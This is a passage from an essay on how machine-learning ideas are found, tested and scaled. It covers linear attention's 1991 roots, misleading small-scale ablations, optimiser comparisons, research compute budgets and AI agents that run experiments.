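Attention is probably Schmidhuber's strongest case. In 1991 he published a network in which one part learns to change the weights of another as it reads. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that networks of this kind are mathematically equivalent to linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's mechanism. Like the simple form of Titans described earlier, the network stores each value v in a table M under a key k, but it adds the value without correcting for what the table already returns:

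M_new = M + vkᵀ

To look something up, it multiplies the table by a query q. The result is a sum of the stored values, with value i weighted by kᵢ·q, which is larger when the key and the query match well.

The transformer of 2017 gives value i this weight instead (leaving out a scaling factor):

exp(kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q)

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the token the model needs has a match of 10 while every other token has a match of 1. With linear attention, that token gets 10/1,009 of the total weight, or about 1%. With the transformer's formula, it gets 89%, so a transformer can pick one fact out of a long text. The 1991 table has a fixed size, and if its keys are lists of 64 numbers, it can hold at most 64 values without mixing them up.

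*Five Months in Munich*, a reply to Ha and Schmidhuber, accepts that linear attention goes back to the early 1990s. It also lists other contributions of the 2017 transformer paper, such as running several attention operations side by side, a training recipe, and calculations that suited the available chips. It treats the transformer as the product of a long development and credits both the inventors and the people who made the idea work at scale.

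So the 1991 literature contained a relative of the transformer, though it would probably have been much worse at finding details in a long document. Gated DeltaNet, one of the fixed-size memories described earlier, descends from this 1991 design and adds a way to correct and erase old entries. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of the layers of Qwen3-Next, a model it released in September 2025.

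### Picking winners in advance

Every technique in the table succeeded, so the table can't show how often a published idea succeeds. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. If one in a thousand contained something AGI needs, a laboratory would have to find those five papers among thousands of others that also reported good results.

A fairer test is to choose a date and check which later techniques were already in print. At the start of 2016, seven of the eight had appeared in some early version, but only four in a form close to today's. The transformer had not appeared at all. If the same holds for AGI, most of the missing ideas are probably in the literature in some version, but about half of them still need a substantial addition. Eight techniques is a small sample, and this test still leaves out anything that nobody has made work yet.

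Even a complete idea can be hard to recognise. Backpropagation, the method that calculates the gradients for nearly all neural networks, appeared in its modern form in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis on rounding errors. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that many people had invented it before his famous 1986 paper. Hinton also said that machine-learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation when a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at reading handwritten digits. This was reasonable given the evidence they had. The advantage of deep networks became clear only with more data and faster chips, most famously in 2012, when the network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest after training on 1.2 million photographs.

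Long-range planning may be a case like this today. In the strongest world-model results described earlier, people still chose the intermediate goals. Schmidhuber says that his work of 1990 solves this problem, at least in principle. One network learns to estimate the cost c of getting from any situation to any other. Another proposes a halfway point m between the start s and the goal g, and training adjusts m to reduce

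c(s, m) + c(m, g)

If the penalty for a move is the square of its length, going straight from 0 to 10 has a penalty of 100. Stopping at 5 reduces the total to 50, and gradient descent will find that stopping point.

This is easy for positions on a line, because every point between two positions is also a position. It is much less clear what lies halfway between an empty office and a profitable company, or how a network would learn to estimate the difficulty of getting there. The 1990 work might solve long-range planning, or it might be a sketch that leaves out the hardest part. A laboratory can find out only by trying it, and a failed first attempt would not settle the question.

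*New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes the more optimistic prediction that if scaling stopped working, laboratories would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have until one worked. That seems plausible for ideas like Muon, which proved useful in a small model within weeks, but less so for ideas like LSTM, which needed years of additions, or backpropagation, which did worse than a rival method on a standard test.

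### Ideas that laboratories keep to themselves

Published papers also no longer cover everything researchers know. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on strategically important topics for six months. So an idea that outsiders think is missing may already be in use.

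Secrets of this kind don't seem to last long. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), they spread when researchers gossip, change employers, or work out a rival's method from public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps others reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Carmack noticed in 2023 that large companies could copy one another's work within a couple of months because they all hired from the same pool of researchers. He thought this shared pool also led them to pursue the same ideas, which was one reason he worked independently.

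OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1 when it released a preview in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method, 130 days later. But OpenAI had probably known the main idea for longer. In November 2023, about 14 months before R1's release, Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which Reuters later linked to the company's work on reasoning.

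Open-weight models give a broader measure of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a combined index of benchmarks to compare them with the best models the public could use. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity.

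These delays suggest that important ideas spread within months, but they measure when rival models reached similar scores rather than when companies learned the ideas. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when its weights came out. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned a rival's method on release day would still need to train a new model, which might take three months. So Moonshot, which makes Kimi, probably had much of what it needed before Fable 5.1 appeared, or found a shortcut.

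Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs, without knowing how its makers produced those abilities. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI doubts that distillation fully explains the three-month lag, because strong reasoning models usually also need reinforcement learning of their own. But distillation makes the lag weaker evidence that the underlying ideas have spread.

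News of failed experiments probably spreads more slowly than news of successful ones. A successful product gives rivals a reason to try the same method, but when a laboratory spends months testing a published idea on a large model and then drops it, outsiders often don't hear about it. Another laboratory may then repeat the test.

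## Why ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones

A laboratory usually has to judge published ideas by their results in small models, because it can't afford a full-sized run for each one. Those results can make an idea look useful when it does nothing for a large model, or useless when it would help a large model a great deal.

### From a small test to a large run

The usual starting point is an ablation, in which researchers train two models that differ in one component and compare them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, describes one that tested whether a mixture-of-experts model would work better with many small experts than with a few large ones. One model had 32 experts per layer and used 2 for each token, while the other had 128 smaller experts and used 8. Both had 17.8 billion parameters, with 2 billion active for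 each token, and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The model with smaller experts scored 24.1 on a mathematics test, compared with 19.6 for the other model, and 32.5 on a programming test, compared with 29.7. MiniMax then put 256 small experts in each layer of M2, its full-sized model.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. M2 has 9.8 billion active parameters and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, so pretraining it took nearly 290 times as much compute as training either test model. Comparing the two test models can show that an idea helps at their size, but not whether it will still help with that much more compute.

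Researchers measure how the benefit changes by repeating the comparison at several model sizes, a series often called a ladder. They fit a curve to each method's results and extend both curves to the size they want to build. Then they choose a recipe and commit to the large run without knowing whether the curves will keep their shape.

The curves have to be very accurate. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that if loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. A method equivalent to 10% more compute would therefore lower the loss by only about half a percent, and a poorly chosen setting can easily raise it by more than that.

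### A saving that changes with compute

Researchers express a new method's value as its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, and the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

Papers often report the gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute instead. Suppose both methods follow the scaling law with the same irreducible loss but different exponents. Then

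f(C) = k · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain keeps growing. If it has the smaller one, its gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, at which point the new method is worse than the old.

The group first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most of the innovations they tested gave gains of less than 2×. A newer activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) gave 1.17×, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×. Rescaling signals before each layer's main calculation, instead of after it, gave 1.87×. Different schedules for the learning rate (the size of each training step) made less than 5% difference.

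Multiplying all the separate gains, including the move from an LSTM to an early transformer, predicts a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. That figure comes from fitted curves, and individual training runs give 5.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing changes separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T, because the rest of the car wasn't built for it, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. A laboratory therefore can't find the best recipe by testing ideas one at a time and multiplying the results.

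They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows as roughly C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a ratio of about 77. Nothing else in the experiments changed the exponent by much. It was 0.089 for a transformer without four of the later improvements, and switching to an older optimiser also made little difference.

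Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold a year. If much of that improvement came from methods whose gain grows with compute, a laboratory that kept using little compute would have seen far less of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain since the LSTM is about 3,360× for a 2023 frontier compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, but only about 20× at 10^16.

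The first of those figures is very uncertain. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, so the largest was about one eight-thousandth the size of M2, and the 2023 budget is well over 10,000 times the compute used to train it. If the results at 10^16 operations stayed the same but the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485×. If the gap were 25% larger, it would be 35,860×. The models also read only 128 tokens at a time, which gives a transformer little chance to use its ability to look far back. The group also notes that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The finding that transformers gain more at larger scale is still fairly solid, since an earlier study of speech models found the same pattern.

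### Eleven optimisers and a badly tuned rival

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models. It gives each weight its own step size, based on that weight's recent gradients, and shrinks all the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). Newer optimisers, including Muon, reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, according to their developers.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven optimisers, including AdamW, and found that many of the gains reported for newer optimisers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the newer optimisers.

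The group therefore tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. After that, no rival beat AdamW by more than 1.4×, and the advantage shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, where the group tested three of the ten rivals, the advantage was about 1.1×. The fitted curves predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Moonshot successfully trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with Muon. That doesn't refute the prediction, because it doesn't show how Kimi K2 would have done with AdamW.

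The ranking also depended on the amount of training data and on when the optimisers were compared. Muon did best with the usual amount of data, but two other optimisers, Soap and Kron, overtook it when models trained on eight or more times as much. Some loss curves also crossed near the end of training, as the learning rate fell, so researchers who compared optimisers halfway through could pick the wrong winner. Semenov and colleagues found two other optimisers ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because Semenov's team updated the weights after much smaller batches of text, which suited their smaller set of chips.

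The result can also depend on whether methods are compared by data or by training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but that AdamW was ahead on language models when compared by time, because Muon's calculations took up over half of the training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that, in image and video generators with up to 15 billion parameters, Muon kept its advantage per training step at every size, but its extra calculations cancelled some or all of it. Wen and colleagues say good engineering can keep that overhead below 10%, so a laboratory that tests Muon with inefficient code may reject it mainly because of the code.

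### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Muon's measured advantage may have shrunk only because its settings stopped suiting the larger models. AdamW's learning rate shows how this can happen. A unit in a neural network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If the inputs are all about 1 and the changes all push the same way, the unit's output moves by about nη. With η = 0.001, that is 0.26 in a layer with 256 inputs and 4.1 in a layer with 4,096. A learning rate that was ideal for the smaller model may therefore make the larger one unstable. Dividing η by 16 in the larger model brings the change back to 0.26.

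The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting a model's settings as it gets wider. A laboratory can tune a small model thoroughly and then calculate the settings for a large one, which would be too expensive to tune directly. The rules depend on the optimiser. Muon, for example, already controls the strength of the update to a whole matrix, so its learning rate for the square matrices inside the network should stay the same at every width.

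Qiu and colleagues worked out such rules for several optimisers and reduced the weight decay in proportion to width. With these changes, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4× over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled both of Muon's settings by the rule that suits AdamW, the advantage fell below 1.1× in the largest model.

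Wen and some of the same colleagues later reached a similar diagnosis in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which links the shrinking advantage to the standard use of constant weight decay. Their remedy, Hyperball, drops weight decay and keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, so the learning rate directly sets how far the matrix turns at each step. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% more efficient than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. As models got wider or deeper, the best learning rate changed by a factor of 1.4 with Hyperball and by a factor of 2 to 4 without it. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

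Muon's apparent failure at scale was therefore probably due in large part to settings that weren't adjusted. But it may have another problem in still larger models. In the simple version of Muon's formula described earlier, each round makes a weak direction in the gradient about 1.5 times as strong. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured the strengths of these directions in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that in some late layers they fall almost in proportion to model size. In a model ten times as large, they would be about a ninth as strong, and the simple formula would need five or six extra rounds to compensate. The standard number of rounds would leave those directions too weak in a frontier model. DeepSeek-V4, a recent frontier-scale model, uses ten rounds of a more accurate formula.

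Rules for transferring settings also have limits. The theory behind μP describes extremely wide networks that train for a fixed number of steps, whereas real models train for longer as they grow. Qiu and colleagues found that the basic rules worked poorly for Soap until they split its calculations into blocks of fixed size. They also cite a larger study in which μP set AdamW's learning rate much too high, and they advise caution when the width changes more than tenfold. Small errors in the settings may not matter much. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that Muon's best learning rate shifted with width but that the loss was nearly as good at the old value.

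The alternative is to measure how the best settings change as models grow and fit a curve to the results. In their first paper, Wen and colleagues tuned models of up to about half a billion parameters and predicted AdamW's settings for 1.2 billion. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. That is impressive, but the model was only a little more than twice the size of the largest used to make the prediction.

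### How small runs misjudged the scaling rule

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small training runs to work out how a laboratory should divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. As Gundlach and colleagues state the rule, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With 100 times the compute, a laboratory would build a model 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, so the same laboratory should increase each about tenfold. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

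Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much more compute the older rule needs, assuming the newer one is correct. At 10^19 operations, the two rules need almost exactly the same compute to reach the same loss. At 10^21 the older rule needs about 1.8 times as much, and at 10^23 about 7 times as much. Experiments at the smallest of these budgets would have given little sign of a problem. The real waste may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because it isn't clear how many developers followed the older rule exactly.

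Later work, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise, traced the error to the small runs. One cause was leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count. This table stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and makes up a large part of a small model. In the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained, it has 50,257 rows of 256 numbers, or about 13 million of the 29 million parameters. In M2, a table with 200,064 rows of 3,072 numbers is less than 1% of the total. Leaving the table out hardly changes the count for a large model but nearly halves it for a small one, which distorts the slope of any line through both. Another cause was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues kept it the same length in every run, so it took up too much of the short runs.

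This error took two years to correct, even though it was about loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict best. Specific abilities are harder to predict.

### MiniMax's changing choice of attention

Before its M2 model, MiniMax built MiniMax-Text-01, which combined layers of full attention with layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, to reduce the compute needed for long texts. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Haohai Sun, who leads pretraining at MiniMax, gives an unusually frank account of what happened.

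The company's small hybrid models did as well as full-attention models on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. To say which river runs through the birthplace of a letter's author, for example, a model has to find the author, then the birthplace, then the river. MiniMax designed new small-scale tests for this weakness and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun didn't know whether those tests would predict performance in a still larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

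Better tests help only if a small model can do the task at all. If one design solves 40% of a set of problems and another solves 60%, about 50 attempts with each are enough to separate the scores by two standard errors. If the problems are harder and the designs solve only 2% and 3%, it takes about 2,000 attempts with each. Sun says the compute needed for a clear signal grows "astronomically" with difficulty, which is a problem for a project meant to save compute.

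For M2, MiniMax also tried a hybrid with sliding windows, in which some layers let each token see only the recent part of the text. It took models that had already trained with full attention, converted some of the layers, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The technical report compares the result with full attention at M2's full size:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
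|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |

Tests on short texts alone would have made the more efficient design look just as good. In this case, the damage came from the length of the text, not the size of the model. M2 kept full attention in every layer.

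The conversion may have caused this failure more than sliding windows did. Sun explains that the attention units that retrieve distant details form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly move them. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might have developed differently. OpenAI uses sliding windows in gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose design surprised Sun's team, and Alibaba has used a hybrid with linear attention. An idea that one laboratory drops may work for another with different data and training methods.

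MiniMax changed course again in May 2026, about seven months after Sun's post, according to the dates in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026). Its M3 model uses sparse attention, which *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The model divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A scoring step that takes little compute estimates which blocks matter for the current token, and ordinary attention then examines only the 16 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens in all. Unlike a sliding window, this method can reach any part of the text.

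This time MiniMax published a much larger test. It trained models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. This took about 18 times as much compute as its ablations on experts and a sixteenth as much as M2's pretraining. A model that used sparse attention almost from the start scored 67.2 on MMLU and 77.5 on finding details in 32,000 tokens, while one with full attention scored 67.0 and 75.0. MiniMax also converted a model trained with full attention to sparse attention. After extra training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on a set of tests with 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention, but on another set it was about two points worse at picking out relevant documents.

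MiniMax says that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities". The evidence for this is much better than it was for the first hybrid, but the published comparisons of quality stop at 128,000 tokens, while M3 accepts a million. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains in long-context retrieval, and they haven't yet tested the method in reinforcement learning, where numerical errors in Lightning Attention caused serious problems for an earlier MiniMax model. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists recent releases with sparse attention from Alibaba's Qwen team and from LongCat.

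Converting an existing model takes less compute than training a new one, so it is a useful way to test an idea at a realistic size. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, converting a model to sparse attention took 400 billion tokens, or 13% of a full training run. But on most of the tests of code, images and video, the converted model did worse than the one trained with sparse attention almost from the start. It also did worse than the full-attention model on many of those tests. If MiniMax had tried only the conversion, it would have underestimated sparse attention.

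### Ideas that only work at scale

Sparse attention also shows how a small test can reject something useful. Putting the test model's dimensions into Lai and colleagues' cost formulas gives the factor by which it reduces the calculations for attention in a text of N tokens:

saving = 16,384N / (512N + 67,000,000)

The 512N term is the computation needed to score the blocks, which still grows with the length of the text. The 67 million is the fixed amount needed to examine 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the method saves almost no computation and adds complexity. It cuts computation by a factor of 16 at 131,000 tokens and 28 at about a million. Researchers who worked only with short texts would have had no reason to keep it.

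A method can even be worse than what it replaces at small scale and better at large scale. Suppose a new architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.5× at 10^18 operations, meaning it needs twice the compute to match the old one, and the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It breaks even at 10^19 and reaches 8× at 10^22. A rival improvement has a gain of 1.4× at 10^18, but the gain shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase, falling to 0.57× at 10^22. A laboratory that tested both only at 10^18 would choose the rival, even though the new architecture is far better at 10^22.

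Researchers have seen milder versions of this. Gundlach and colleagues left mixtures of experts out of their own ablations because they are hard to train and measure properly in very small models. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) studied a version of Muon that varies its weight decay during training, and found that comparisons with poorly tuned ordinary Muon had exaggerated its benefit about tenfold. But the small advantage that remained after tuning grew with model size, a trend the original results did not show. If it continued, the method would be worth using in a large model. The trend may not continue, because it rests on only three sizes, and the largest model in the study had only 15 million active parameters.

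Nobody knows how many good ideas laboratories have abandoned because of poor results in small models. A laboratory finds out when an idea fails in a large run, but an idea that fails in a small one usually isn't tested again. A researcher who later finds it in the literature will see the disappointing result and move on.

The advantages of sparse memory updates and test-time training, discussed in earlier sections, could also shrink in a frontier model, as Muon's did under the usual settings, or grow, as the transformer's did. Researchers can get some warning by testing an idea in models of several sizes, provided they check whether the gain grows or shrinks as well as how large it is. But a trend estimated from three small models is easily wrong, and adding larger models quickly increases the compute needed. If each model is ten times as large as the last and trained on ten times as much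 data, it takes about a hundred times as much compute to train.

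## What it costs to find the right combination, and whether AI can speed the search

AI laboratories spend several times as much on the work leading up to a final training run as on the run itself. Part of that work is running experiments to find out which ideas help a large model, and which help only in combination. AI agents have begun to write and run these experiments. How much time they save depends on whether a shortage of researchers or of chips has been slowing the search.

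### Where research compute goes

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which only about $500 million (9.6%) went to the final runs that produced released models. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million on final runs, and MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million. The companies spent the rest on experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

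Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research compute when they sold shares to the public in January 2026, but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu calculated that from the number of operations a model needed:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The cost estimate for pretraining assumes a utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. MiniMax's M2 took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations to pretrain. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, that would have cost about $2.5 million, but the assumed ranges give a cost of $1.4 million to $6.3 million.

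The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year. Most of the $500 million is for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that this model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Middle values for the chips, days and price put the cost at about $390 million. If all three were at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the year's spending on research compute.

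MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run because researchers have to fix bugs and restart failed jobs. If utilisation were 30% in the final run and 15% elsewhere, a final run that took 10% of the spending would do 18% of the computation.

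Budgets have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and that it divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. With the same split, it would spend $25 billion on research compute in 2026, five times as much as in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025. OpenAI now expects to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*.

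### Ten ideas and nine full-sized tests

Suppose a laboratory had the $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs in 2024, and used all of it to test ten published ideas. This is generous, since some of that money went on data and other work. The ten ideas make 1,023 combinations of at least one idea, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. Testing all of them at full size would cost over $500 billion. Smaller tests go further:

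| Compute per test | Price | Tests for $4.5 billion | Enough to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the final run | $500 million | 9 | Nine of the ten ideas, one at a time |
| A tenth | $50 million | 90 | Every single idea and every pair |
| A hundredth | $5 million | 900 | Every combination of up to six ideas |

A laboratory can save money by adding one idea at a time. It tests all ten separately, keeps the best, tests each of the other nine in combination with it, and continues until no remaining idea helps. This takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 tests, which the laboratory can afford if it runs them at a tenth of full scale.

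The method fails when ideas help only together. For example, a memory layer that can store new facts would be useless without a training method that teaches the model when to look them up, and the training would be useless without the layer. Each would lose in every round, even if the pair were the best addition on the list. Testing each idea alone and every pair also takes 55 tests and would find this pair, but it would miss three ideas that need one another. Adding every triple brings the total to 175 tests.

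As a compromise, the laboratory could run those 175 tests at a hundredth of full scale, repeat the best 20 at a tenth, and try the best five at full size, for just under $4.4 billion. But the early rounds are the least reliable, since small tests are often a poor guide to what helps a large model. If the right combination has an even chance of surviving each of the two cuts, the laboratory will discard it three times out of four. Careful tuning would make the early rounds fairer, but trying five learning rates for each of the 175 combinations would use up nearly the whole budget.

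More money doesn't necessarily help. If OpenAI spends $25 billion on research compute this year and final runs still take a tenth of it, each full-sized test costs $2.5 billion, and the remaining $22.5 billion again buys nine. That remainder would buy 450 tests at the old price of $50 million, but each test model would be a fiftieth of full scale rather than a tenth, as before.

The search also takes time. When a laboratory adds ideas one by one, each round of tests can start only after the previous one finishes. With runs as long as GPT-4.5's, ten full-sized rounds would take at least about two and a half years, even with enough chips to run all the tests in a round at the same time. Running 55 tests at a tenth of that scale would occupy GPT-4.5's whole cluster for 16 to 30 months.

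In practice, researchers can shorten this search. They can stop a bad run early, and they often know from theory that two ideas do the same job. But somebody first has to choose the ten ideas from the thousands of papers published each year.

### Why laboratories prefer safe additions

A laboratory planning a $500 million training run might consider a small change with a 60% chance of cutting the compute it needs by 10%. The expected saving is $30 million, and a $5 million test may be enough to decide whether to adopt the change. The laboratory might also consider replacing the transformer with a new architecture that has a 5% chance of cutting the compute by two thirds. The expected saving is only about $17 million, and the test would need to be larger because a small one gives little evidence about a new architecture. If the test cost $50 million, the laboratory would have to make three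 $500 million runs before the expected savings covered it.

These numbers are invented, but the real incentives are similar. The transformer has had years of tuning and has specialised code, whereas nobody has worked out the right settings for a replacement. A failed flagship run would also set a laboratory back by months, and the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading public ones.

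Competitors would also benefit from a success. Denain and Wu point out that if exploration takes most of the money, a rival that learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. On the 2024 figures, a company that knew OpenAI's exact recipes would have needed $500 million instead of $5 billion. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as one would expect of a company that skips some of the exploration, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether rivals generally save money this way.

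Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart. That may be partly because such ideas are rare, but a laboratory that mostly tests small changes will also find few large improvements.

The calculation includes only the compute a new method would save. A method that gave models an ability they now lack, such as learning a job over several months, could be worth far more than a cheaper training run. Investors in AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are betting on gains of that kind. The two companies have no flagship transformer to protect, but they have smaller computing budgets than OpenAI.

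### Agents that run experiments

A research agent reads the existing code, proposes a change, writes it, starts a run, looks at the results and decides what to try next. People still usually choose the goal and the measure of success.

In an early result from 2025, discoveries by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut the training time of a language model by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That saves $5 million on a $500 million run.

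Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making a small model's training code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so this result does not mean real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

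A second experiment was more open-ended. Anthropic asked agents how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and scored each method by

recovered gap = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule for the agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. The agents recovered 97% after a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

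The $5 million spent on one test in the earlier example would pay for nearly 280 projects like this. Agents have made research cheap when small models are enough.

Laboratories also report using AI heavily in everyday work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. A typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

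OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 worth of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose to its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's supply of compute also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

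OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Current agents still need a good deal of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### How much faster research has become

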